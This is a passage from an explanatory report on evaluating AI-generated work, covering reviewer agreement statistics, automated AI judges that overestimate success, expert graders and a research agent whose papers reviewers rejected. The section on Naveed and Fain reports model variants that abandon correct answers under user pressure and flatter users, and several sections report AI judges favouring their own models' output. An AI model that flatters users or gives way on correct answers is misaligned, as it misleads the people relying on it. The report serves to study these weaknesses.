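These flaws also affect Cognition's claim that FrontierCode has far fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode could be a large improvement over a benchmark with this many broken tasks and still have many errors.

### Research papers

Some work has no test for whether it has met its goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote.

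An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It met most of the requirements a machine could check. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied a script that reproduced every result. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so a page count alone would have disqualified them.

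The authors' objections were much more serious. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The second paper was supposed to present a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments had run correctly, but they did not support the conclusion.

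The agent had access to AI reviewers, and its own review assistant never recommended acceptance. The assistant also objected that a few failed signals cannot rule out all the others. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it should have tried something else. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two papers cannot show how often AI-generated research fails. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to each question, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw many of the same faults, though that agent found more realistic data. The team could not test what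 Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model would have done because Anthropic had limited its AI research abilities.

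## How far reviewers agree and what they miss

Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They rejected the other 32%, so for each of those changes, at least one of the two decisions was wrong.

Anyone who relies on human review needs to know both whether reviewers agree and whether they are right. For example, two council employees checking the map symbols on large office monitors might agree on almost every icon, yet both accept symbols that are unreadable on a phone. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one accepts an icon and the other rejects it, either somebody has made a mistake or they are applying different standards.

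### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of works on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck, and the amount depends on how much the reviewers accept. Suppose that two reviewers never look at the work and each passes 3% of it at random. They agree whenever both reject a piece or both accept it:

0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9409 + 0.0009 ≈ 94.2%.

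Cohen's kappa is a measure of chance-corrected agreement, which removes this effect. If the reviewers pass shares *a* and *b* of the work, the agreement expected by chance is

*p*<sub>e</sub> = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

and if the agreement actually observed is *p*<sub>o</sub>, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. The table shows two made-up batches of 100 icons with the same percentage agreement.

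| | Half the icons are good | Nearly all the icons are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 47 | 0 |
| Both reviewers reject | 47 | 94 |
| Only the first accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second accepts | 3 | 3 |
| **Percentage agreement** | **94%** | **94%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 94.2% |
| **Kappa** | **0.88** | **−0.03** |

In the second batch, the reviewers never accepted the same icon, so the council would not know which of the six accepted icons to use. But kappa is unstable when so little work passes. If both reviewers had accepted just one of the icons they both rejected, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.22.

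### Agreement on the Remote Labor Index

With the final instructions, the Remote Labor Index's reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, barely more often than two reviewers who never look at the work would. This doesn't mean that they judged at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can't be calculated without each reviewer's pass rate, and Mazeika and colleagues publish only the final results. Small differences in those rates change kappa a lot. At 94.4% agreement, it is 0.04 if each reviewer passes 3% of the work, 0.41 if each passes 5%, and 0.69 if each passes 10%.

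The published totals allow a rough estimate of kappa. In the first test, 27 of 1,680 pieces of AI-generated work (1.6%) succeeded. If two reviewers both passed about that share and disagreed on another 5.6%, each passed 4.4% on average, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. This assumes that the 94.4% agreement figure refers to pairs of reviewers choosing between pass and fail, which the paper does not state.

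Two people who each passed 8% of the work at random would also have met the 85% target that the researchers set during training.

The researchers' audits are therefore better evidence than the agreement figure. They checked every success, so few false passes are likely to remain. They also found no wrong rejections in 50 random projects, but this is weaker evidence. If only 1.6% of the work was acceptable, a random sample of 50 would contain no acceptable work about 44% of the time, and a reviewer who rejected everything without looking at it would make no mistakes on such a sample.

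Agreement was much lower when reviewers compared two AI systems' attempts and could prefer either one or call it a tie. Two reviewers gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, but it is higher if the three answers are not equally common. Reviewers preferred opposite attempts in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 22% if they had picked among the three answers at random. In the remaining 37%, one reviewer saw a tie and the other had a preference, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

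The researchers expect reviewers to agree less often on passing and failing as AI-generated work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced reviewers and giving them more time. But a drop in agreement would not necessarily mean that reviewers had become less reliable. If two reviewers each accepted 41.3% of a system's work, the rate that Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026, they would agree by chance only 52% of the time. Agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of 0.59, well above the estimate for 2025.

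### How a criterion's wording affects agreement

Reviewers who apply written criteria can also disagree about what the words mean. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement for nine criteria in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots behave in ways that may make users emotionally dependent on them, such as flattering users or claiming to have feelings.

Six people labelled 180 chatbot replies, 20 for each criterion. They worked in pairs to judge whether each reply broke the criterion.

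| What the chatbot must not do | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use words such as "we" or "ours" as if it were human | 95% | 0.90 |
| Invent personal details, such as a body or a hobby | 95% | 0.90 |
| Use tactics to prolong the conversation | 95% | 0.90 |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 0.76 |
| Express emotions of its own | 85% | 0.68 |
| Offer itself as a replacement for human relationships | 85% | 0.63 |
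| Fail to say it is an AI when a user treats it as a person | 80% | 0.59 |
| Go along with a user's wrong or questionable claims | 80% | 0.57 |
| Use hesitant or overly casual speech to seem human | 75% | 0.47 |

Reviewers can find a "we" just by reading the reply. To judge whether a chatbot is too deferential, they have to decide whether the user's claim is questionable and then whether the reply went along with it, and they can disagree on either point. Reviewers agree least about casual speech, which breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the chatbot seem human.

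But vagueness doesn't explain the whole table. "Tactics to prolong the conversation" sounds as vague as deference, yet the reviewers agreed on it as often as on pronouns. Huang and colleagues' fuller wording of that rule gives examples, such as cliffhangers and encouragements to return, which may have helped the reviewers agree.

The samples are also small, so the difference between 95% for pronouns and 80% for deference is three replies out of 20. The true rates could plausibly be 76% to 99% for pronouns and 58% to 92% for deference. Who the reviewers are may matter as much as the wording. In an earlier trial, three pairs of reviewers each judged 30 replies, and kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 between pairs, although each pair saw different replies. All the reviewers belonged to the research group, so outsiders with the same instructions might agree less.

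An organisation can run the same kind of trial before it adopts a criterion. If two people apply it to 20 pieces of work and disagree on five, those five will show which of its words they read differently.

### Training and checking reviewers

Clear wording is only part of what makes reviewers consistent. *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a thorough system for preparing reviewers and checking them as they work. Thirty participants rated the naturalness of 6,049 AI-generated images from 1 to 5. They also rated each image's technical quality (faults such as blur) and whether the scene made sense.

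Participants first practised on ten example images for each aspect. The researchers replaced general labels such as "bad" and "very good" with descriptions written for each question. Participants had to rate an image's overall naturalness before the other two aspects, so that thinking about those aspects would not influence the overall rating. They then chose the main factor behind each of the other two ratings, such as blur or an illogical layout.

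The researchers shuffled the images and divided them into sessions of about 400, with at least 15 minutes' rest between sessions. A session took nearly two hours, or about 18 seconds per image. Each session included ten planted images that experts had already rated. To continue to the next session, a participant had to come within one point of the experts' ratings on more than 70% of the planted images.

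Even so, agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with many reviewers and graded scores, was 0.37 for overall naturalness, 0.32 for technical quality and 0.33 for whether the scene made sense. Chen and colleagues then removed two participants whose ratings had little correlation with the average, which raised these figures to 0.41, 0.39 and 0.38. Removing people who disagree with the rest raises agreement whether they were careless or just saw the images differently.

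Those two participants apparently passed the planted-image test every time, because the published total of 907,350 answers includes a full set from all 30. The test was lenient, since someone who clicked 3 for every image would be within one point of any expert rating from 2 to 4.

A stricter test would still need more than ten items. Suppose reviewers give pass or fail verdicts on ten planted works and must get at least eight right. Someone who flips a coin passes the test only about 5% of the time, but a reviewer who judges 80% of work correctly fails it about a third of the time. Ten items are enough to catch people who guess, but not to reliably separate a fair reviewer from a good one unless results are combined over many sessions.

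All participants had the practice round and the planted images, so the study cannot show how much either helped. The same is true of several other precautions, although researchers have good reasons to use them.

One option is to hide who made the work from reviewers, as METR did. Reviewers who know that an AI system wrote something may all be harsher, or all more lenient. This can raise agreement while making the verdicts less accurate, so a drop in agreement when authorship is hidden is not necessarily a bad sign.

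The Remote Labor Index randomised which of two AI systems' attempts came first. If reviewers tend to favour the first attempt when the choice is close, randomising means this bias helps both systems about equally. This makes the average result fairer but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

Written reasons show why two reviewers disagreed. If one rejects a video because it has no sound and the other never turned on the speakers, the instructions should include checking the audio. If both noticed a rough transition but only one thought it mattered, they need a clearer standard for judging transitions.

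### When reviewers make the same mistake

For the comparisons between AI systems, Mazeika and colleagues called in a third reviewer only when the first two disagreed. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

This works only if each reviewer is right more than half the time, and a smaller test by Huang and colleagues shows that they aren't always. Seven people each looked at ten pairs of messages to a chatbot, one written by a real user and the other an AI model's rewrite, and tried to pick the real one. Guessing would have produced about 35 correct answers out of 70, but they gave only 20, and nobody got more than five out of ten.

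Huang and colleagues conclude that people cannot distinguish the rewrites from real messages, but people who were only guessing would be right about half the time. These participants seem to have noticed a difference but misread it, perhaps because they shared a mistaken idea of how people write to chatbots. In a second round, with rewrites that an AI filter had rejected as unnatural, they gave 25 correct answers out of 70.

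Adding reviewers and taking the majority verdict would make such a result worse. If each reviewer is right 29% of the time, the majority of three is right about 20% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. A planted message with a known author would reveal this problem, which can't be found by comparing the reviewers' verdicts with each other.

### Approval and accuracy

Ordinary users review the output of many AI systems, rating each answer by their impression of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people described what they wanted from AI and mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The paper's own experiments suggest that users' ratings are a poor guide to truthfulness.

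The researchers made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One had to put accuracy ahead of agreement and stay respectful, two had to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and the default had no special instructions. They first tested all four on general knowledge questions. On another set of questions, a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, usually a wrong one.

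Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales. The last two columns show how many points higher each version scored than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
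|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that held on to correct answers best got the lowest ratings, and participants trusted it less than the default. The ratings of the default and the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly, although accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. A company that saw only the ratings would have dropped its most reliable version and would not have known which one was least reliable.

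The experiment does not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so participants had little chance to notice errors. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement, in which case a warmer version could be both accurate and popular.

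In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeable one. But an AI grader rated the final emails about equally good. The tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to make a difference.

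The feedback depended on what users said about the work. When they said they really liked a piece, the default version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When they said they had written it, the figure was 79.5%. The accuracy-first instructions reduced both figures to about 65%. Hiding who wrote the work therefore makes sense for AI reviewers too.

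Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that people comparing answers can prefer one that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful. Training on human approval can therefore increase approval without making answers more correct.

### Marking likely errors

Reviewers might catch more if something drew their attention to doubtful passages. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a field experiment in which the consultancy Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this. The 140 participants, all research professionals at Accenture, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from text that ChatGPT had produced. One group received plain text, a second received text with possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third received text with correct passages highlighted as well.

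MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that adding some friction to the review can improve accuracy without significantly increasing review time. The heaviest highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Marking only errors and omissions seemed to give the best balance between accuracy and time.

Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, explains in MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* that people tend to fixate on AI-generated text even when they know it may contain mistakes. They need friction, a small interruption that makes them stop and think.

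After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for, and all three groups gave similar answers. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people still overestimated their ability to spot errors. But the question was about awareness, and the researchers did not compare the answers with how many errors each person found. The result fits the simpler explanation that the highlighting helped while it was on the page but taught people little they could use without it.

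Chakraborty, who is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no figures for the improvement. He also calls the highlighting tool hypothetical, so its highlights may have been more accurate than a working product's.

There is little more recent evidence. In BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline describes a study in which some people received AI output instantly and others faced short delays or prompts to review it. The second group caught more errors in about the same time. The study resembles the Accenture experiment and may be the same one. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which comments on suspected bugs, develops the same idea further.

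Highlighting likely errors could become less useful as AI systems improve. Suppose a tool highlights 80% of wrong sentences and 10% of sound ones. If 20% of the sentences are wrong, two out of three highlighted sentences contain an error. If only 2% are wrong, about one in seven does. Reviewers who keep finding that highlighted sentences are sound may start to ignore the highlighting. The tool also leaves a fifth of the errors unhighlighted, which makes them look safe.

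## How well automated judges match human verdicts

Human review can use up most of the time that an AI system saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 completed professional tasks about 90 times faster than experienced people. But experts averaged 109 minutes reviewing each result, and someone would have to do the task by hand whenever the result fell short. Including the time for review and redoing tasks, using the model was only 1.12 times faster than doing all the work by hand.

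An automated judge could remove much of that review time if its verdicts match the ones people would give. Researchers test whether they match by having people and a judge assess the same work.

### What a judge can inspect

A judge is usually a general-purpose AI model with written instructions and some access to the files. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the judge's instructions for AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long business projects, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That judge receives the task, one criterion and the submitted work as text and images, with notes in place of any content the software can't convert. It must answer pass or fail and give a short reason.

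The automated judge does not receive the source files that the work cites. Its instructions are to check only that a citation is present, specific and well-formed, so an invented figure could pass if its citation looks right. The legal benchmark from the same company, Artificial Analysis, is stricter. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page that also covers the company's other tests, explains that the legal test compares every document with the source files and gives no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication.

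Some judges can also run software. OpenAI's grader for GDPval works without internet access, runs only Python code and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Because of such limits, OpenAI marked 12 of the benchmark's 220 public tasks as ungradable. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index is less restricted. This AI agent opens both the AI system's files and the reference work in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept the AI system's work.

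AI models often favour their own output, so Artificial Analysis uses three models from different companies as judges. A single judge decides every verdict on a given criterion. This limits any favouritism by a judge to the criteria it handles, but no second judge checks its verdicts for mistakes.

### Tuning a judge to past verdicts

If a judge produces scores, its developers have to choose the score at which it accepts a piece of work. Suppose people accepted 32 of 960 pieces. The developers set the threshold just below the judge's 32nd-highest score for those pieces, so the judge also accepts 32.

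The totals now match, but the judge may have accepted different pieces from the human reviewers. Even a judge that gave random scores would accept 32 of the 960 after this tuning. The developers therefore need to compare the verdicts piece by piece. They also need to test the judge on work they did not use to set the threshold, preferably from newer systems, because that is the work it will have to judge.

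### The July 2026 trial

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tested its judge on work by two newer systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It had already tuned the judge's single threshold on work by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of the work by those four systems, and the tuned judge accepted about 3%. This table converts the published rates into numbers of projects out of 240.

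| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 15 (6.25%) | 20 (8.33%) |
| The judge accepted | 43 (17.9%) | 45 (18.8%) |
| False passes, at least | 28 | 25 |
| Share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong, at least | 65% | 56% |

The last two rows follow from the totals alone. If people accept a share *h* of the work and the judge accepts a larger share *j*, at most *h* of the judge's acceptances can be right. The share that is wrong is therefore at least

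(*j* − *h*) / *j*.

For GPT-5.5, the share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong is (17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9, or 65%. The true share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the judge accepted everything that people accepted. If the judge rejected a fifth of that work, 72% of its acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 64% for Opus 4.8 were wrong.

The calculation also treats the human verdicts as correct. The index's 2025 audit could not rule out that reviewers wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work. Even if 5.8% of the rejections here were mistakes and the judge accepted all of that work, 15 of its 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 12 of its 45 for Opus 4.8 would still be wrong.

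Changing the judge's threshold would not have fixed its overestimates. The Center found that, across the range of reasonable settings, the judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success about threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. A much higher threshold could have brought GPT-5.5's total down to 15, but the Center could only have known that 15 was correct from the human reviews the judge was supposed to replace.

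### Why the judge accepted too much

The judge accepted a larger share of the bad work from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 than from the earlier systems. It had accepted only about 3% of all the earlier systems' work, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of their bad work. With GPT-5.5, it accepted at least 28 of the 225 pieces that people rejected, or 12%, and with Opus 4.8 at least 25 of 220, or 11%. The trial shows that an automated judge can pass different proportions of bad work from different systems, unlike the icon checks in the council example, which passed the same proportion of bad icons from both drawing systems.

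When few pieces reach a threshold, the share that pass is also sensitive to changes in the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 3.3% of the work clears lies about 1.84 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by half that distance, 0.92 standard deviations, would increase the share to 17.9%. Scores could rise this much because the work only looks more polished, without satisfying more clients.

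The Center's explanation is that a judge needs the skills that AI agents lack most. It has to operate professional software to inspect a 3D model or a video project properly, so it fails in the same places as the agents it judges. The Center gives the example of GPT-5.5's bathroom design, where a judge can't tell that the attractive picture is fake without opening the 3D file.

The Center does not report whether its judge accepted that project, or which types of project accounted for the false passes. If its explanation is right, false passes should be more common in 3D design than in written reports, and a breakdown by type would show whether they are.

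Better systems may also make judging harder because their remaining faults are smaller. Some of the work from 2025 consisted of childlike drawings or empty files, which few judges would need to inspect closely to reject. More recently, Anthropic's Fable 5 worked on a project for a client who wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The Center considers the result much better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional on close inspection because the rounded prongs that hold the stone show little effort.

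### Why it still ranked the systems well

The judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.90. A judge can overestimate every system's success and still rank the systems correctly, as long as it does so roughly evenly.

With five systems, for example, a correlation of 0.90 would mean that two neighbours had swapped places in the ranking. The Center does not say how many systems it compared, and a correlation based on as few as five would be imprecise. Both new systems were also well ahead of the earlier ones, which makes them easy to rank.

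The judge was less accurate at measuring differences between similar systems. People accepted 20 projects from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only two more from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5. It ranked the pair correctly, but a few different verdicts would have reversed the order.

### OpenAI's grader for GDPval

GDPval's judges compare two pieces of work, so there is no threshold to tune. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the benchmark's 1,320 tasks on their own work. For the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, the input files and two or more unlabelled results, including one by a person, and ranked the results. The results kept their original style, so some experts may still have guessed which system had made them. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

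Patwardhan and colleagues then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They gave each verdict a value of 1 if it favoured the AI system's work, 0 if it favoured the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. If an expert's verdict is *H* and the grader's is *A*, their agreement is

1 − |*H* − *A*|.

Agreement is scored as 0 when two raters have opposite preferences and as half when one has a preference and the other calls a tie. The automated grader's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

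The five-point difference looks small partly because picking winners at random would already score 50% on this measure. The grader scored 15.7 points above that and the experts scored 20.8 above it, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' improvement over guessing.

Agreement with experts was highest for the weakest AI systems, whose work is easy to tell apart from a person's. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work could have scored up to 87.5% agreement. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons, the same grader could have scored at most 61%. A chance-corrected measure such as kappa would reduce this effect. Patwardhan and colleagues considered such measures less suitable because the verdicts were graded, although Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures they name, can handle graded verdicts.

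The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to earlier evidence that AI models favour their own answers. The agreement figures exclude the 12 ungradable tasks and the cases in which the grader broke down, so they cover only work it could open and assess. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method and does not regard the grader as a full substitute.

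The experts' verdicts are also uncertain. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. In another 29%, they rated it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining ratings, nearly half, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the person's. Work that loses a comparison can therefore still be good enough to use, so a client could not rely on a grader's predictions of these comparisons to decide what to accept, even if every prediction were correct.

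### Later graders for the same tasks

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer version of its grader, although the systems it grades have improved a great deal. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with people. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.9%, according to *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* on the German technology news site heise. The five-point difference may no longer hold for work this strong, just as the Center's judge became less accurate on newer systems.

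Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA. Brand and Burnham explain that it originally had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare different AI systems' work. Because it did not use the human results, it could rank the systems but not estimate how often they matched a professional. In June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three and adjusted the scale so that expert human work scored about 1,000 Elo points.

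The current version, 2.1, again bases its scale on an AI model, setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the Artificial Analysis table with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the scores don't clearly separate the top three. The margins also leave out any preference that the judges share but people don't.

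### Closer agreement on narrow questions

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *DrawAI* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), where the automated judge answers much narrower questions. AI agents turned pictures of diagrams, posters, slides and scientific figures into files with editable text and shapes. A similarity score is not enough to assess these files, because one containing only the original picture would look identical but have no editable parts. The benchmark therefore has 39 criteria. A program calculates nine, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra judges the other 30 as yes, partial or no.

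To test the judge, the researchers recruited five people with at least two years' experience editing graphics or slides. After a tutorial and 20 practice examples, the five worked independently without knowing which system had produced each file. For each of the 30 criteria, they answered the same question as the judge about 40 files or parts of files, using the same evidence. The researchers compared the judge's 1,200 answers with the majority view of the five, leaving out cases where the question did not apply.

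| Part of the picture | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Judge gave the same answer as the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.73 | 82.2% |
| Text | 0.75 | 87.3% |
| Formulas | 0.78 | 93.3% |
| Shapes | 0.78 | 84.2% |
| Connecting lines and arrows | 0.69 | 83.0% |
| Tables | 0.66 | 80.1% |

The judge did best on formulas, where the experts also agreed most, and worst on tables, where they agreed least. Some of its apparent mistakes may come from questions that people also interpret differently. But the two columns use different measures, so comparing them can't show whether the judge is as good as an expert. That would require knowing how often one expert gives the same answer as the majority of the others. The percentages also include agreement by chance, which could be large if most answers were "yes".

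In a second test, the experts opened 200 of the files in presentation software and rated their usefulness from 1 (start again) to 5 (ready for reuse with minimal correction). The benchmark's overall scores put the files in almost the same order as the experts' average ratings, with a correlation of 0.94. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of a few AI systems, because it compares scores for individual files. However, the overall score includes the nine calculated criteria, so the agreement is not all due to the judge. The sample also ranged from very bad to very good files, which are easier to order than files of similar quality.

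Cao and colleagues did not test whether the judge is biased towards models from its own family. This matters because three of the 13 models they compared were GPT models, and GPT-5.5 came first overall.

This judge's task was probably easier than that of the Center's judge. It received a rendered image, the editable file and a human-checked list of the picture's parts, so it did not have to operate professional software. It also answered one specific question at a time, while the Center's judge had to decide whether a client would accept a whole project, which could be anything from a floor plan to a piece of music. No study has given the same judge both kinds of question about the same work, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

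### AI code reviewers

*SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares the faults that an AI reviewer finds in code with those that people found, using feedback on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

Comparing an AI reviewer's comments with the problems people found can show what the AI misses, but it is less informative about false alarms. Suppose people found four problems in a patch, and an AI reviewer lists six, including three of those four. It found 75% of the known problems, but its other three comments may be mistakes or real bugs that people overlooked, so someone has to check them. Inserting known bugs, as in the CriticGPT experiment, avoids part of this problem.

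Finding faults is also only part of deciding whether to merge a patch. A reviewer can find three of four problems and still miss the most important one, such as a security hole. If a judge makes the final decision, its verdicts should be compared with maintainers' verdicts on the same patches.

### Ranking, screening and certifying

Organisations can use a judge to rank AI systems, to screen individual pieces of work for human reviewers, or to certify a piece that nobody will review. The evidence is best for ranking. Many of a judge's mistakes cancel out over hundreds of tasks, and the Center's judge ranked systems well even though most of the work it accepted should have been rejected. This does not help when systems are closely matched or when a judge consistently favours one company's models.

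Screening needs an automated judge that can tell better work from worse and rejects little good work. DrawAI's usability test supports the idea that a judge can tell better from worse, at least when files vary widely in quality. If the Center's judge passed everything that human reviewers accepted, the reviewers could have opened only the 43 GPT-5.5 projects it passed instead of all 240. The share of good work among the projects they opened would have risen from 6% to 35%.

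But none of these studies reports how much good work the judge rejects. If the Center's judge had rejected three of the 15 good projects, the same procedure would have lost a fifth of the good work without anyone noticing. A lower threshold would reduce such losses but send more bad work to the reviewers.

The evidence does not support using an automated judge to certify individual pieces of work. At best, 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were good enough for people to accept. To raise that to 90% while still accepting every good project, the judge would have to accept fewer than 1% of the bad ones, but it accepted at least 12%. Asking narrower questions does not solve the problem, because a judge with 85% accuracy on each question and independent errors would get all ten blockers right only about 20% of the time.

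Certification becomes easier as the systems improve, because there is less bad work to accept by mistake. Suppose people would accept 41.3% of a system's work, as they did with Fable 5.2, and a judge accepts all of that and 12% of the rest. About 85% of the judge's acceptances would then be right. But this assumes the judge accepts no larger a share of the bad work than it did with GPT-5.5. That share had more than tripled since the earlier systems, and the Center has published no judge results for Fable 5.

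## How recognisability can be specified

DrawAI's automated judge answered narrow questions about each picture. Such questions are harder to write for creative qualities, because two people can disagree about whether a drawing is original without either being able to point to a mistake. Recognisability ought to be easier to specify, because a drawing is recognisable if viewers who have not seen the brief can tell what it depicts. If nobody can turn this into a usable requirement, there is little hope of writing one for originality or charm.

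### Four measures

The town council's drawing of a bicycle that looks like a pair of glasses shows how much depends on the measure.

| Measure | Likely result for the "glasses" drawing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale: viewers say how recognisable the drawing is, from 1 to 5 | Viewers see a clear pair of glasses and give it a 5 | False pass |
| Free naming: viewers write down what they see | Viewers write "glasses" | Correct rejection |
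| Choice from a list: viewers pick from bicycle, tree, fish and fountain | Most pick "bicycle", because nothing else on the list has two circles | False pass |
| Machine classifier: an AI model picks a label | The answer depends on the labels and on the pictures it learned from | Unpredictable |

A rating scale records how sure viewers are, so a drawing counts as a success even when they confidently misidentify it. For example, two viewers can both give a drawing a 5 when one sees a dog and the other sees a wolf.

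Free naming is closest to the definition, but someone has to mark the answers. "Bike" is right and "glasses" is wrong, but "wheels" and "exercise machine" are less clear, and a marker whose list leaves out "cycle" will reject good icons. Free naming also needs a subject that has a name. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz, 2024) compared drawings of alien animals by people and AI systems. Viewers could confirm that they see an animal in such a drawing, but there is no correct name for it.

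A list makes marking easy but lets viewers guess. With *n* options, a random guess is right 1/*n* of the time, so if a share *o* of viewers pick the right answer, the share who really recognise the drawing is

(*o* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

If 70% of viewers choose "bicycle" from four options, about 60% recognised it, assuming the rest guessed at random. This correction doesn't work if the drawing looks like glasses, because viewers can still choose "bicycle" by ruling out the tree, the fish and the fountain. Adding "glasses" to the list would expose the fault, but someone has to think of it first. To find such options, the council could ask a few people to name the drawing without a list, then add their wrong answers.

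*Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) used a machine classifier to measure how recognisable AI-generated copies of handwritten symbols were. The classifier chose among 20 symbols, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time. A second type of classifier only partly agreed with the first on which symbols were easy, with a rank correlation of 0.62. A classifier examines the image file directly, so it may pick up details that a visitor can't see on a phone. An icon generator trained on the classifier's score could learn to exploit such details.

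### PainterBench

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) uses a rating scale. It gives AI agents a task that psychologists have long used to test people's creativity, which is to complete a drawing from a fragment. An agent starts with a canvas that is blank except for one black shape. Twenty of the 30 shapes are loose lines, and the other ten are outlines of objects such as scissors.

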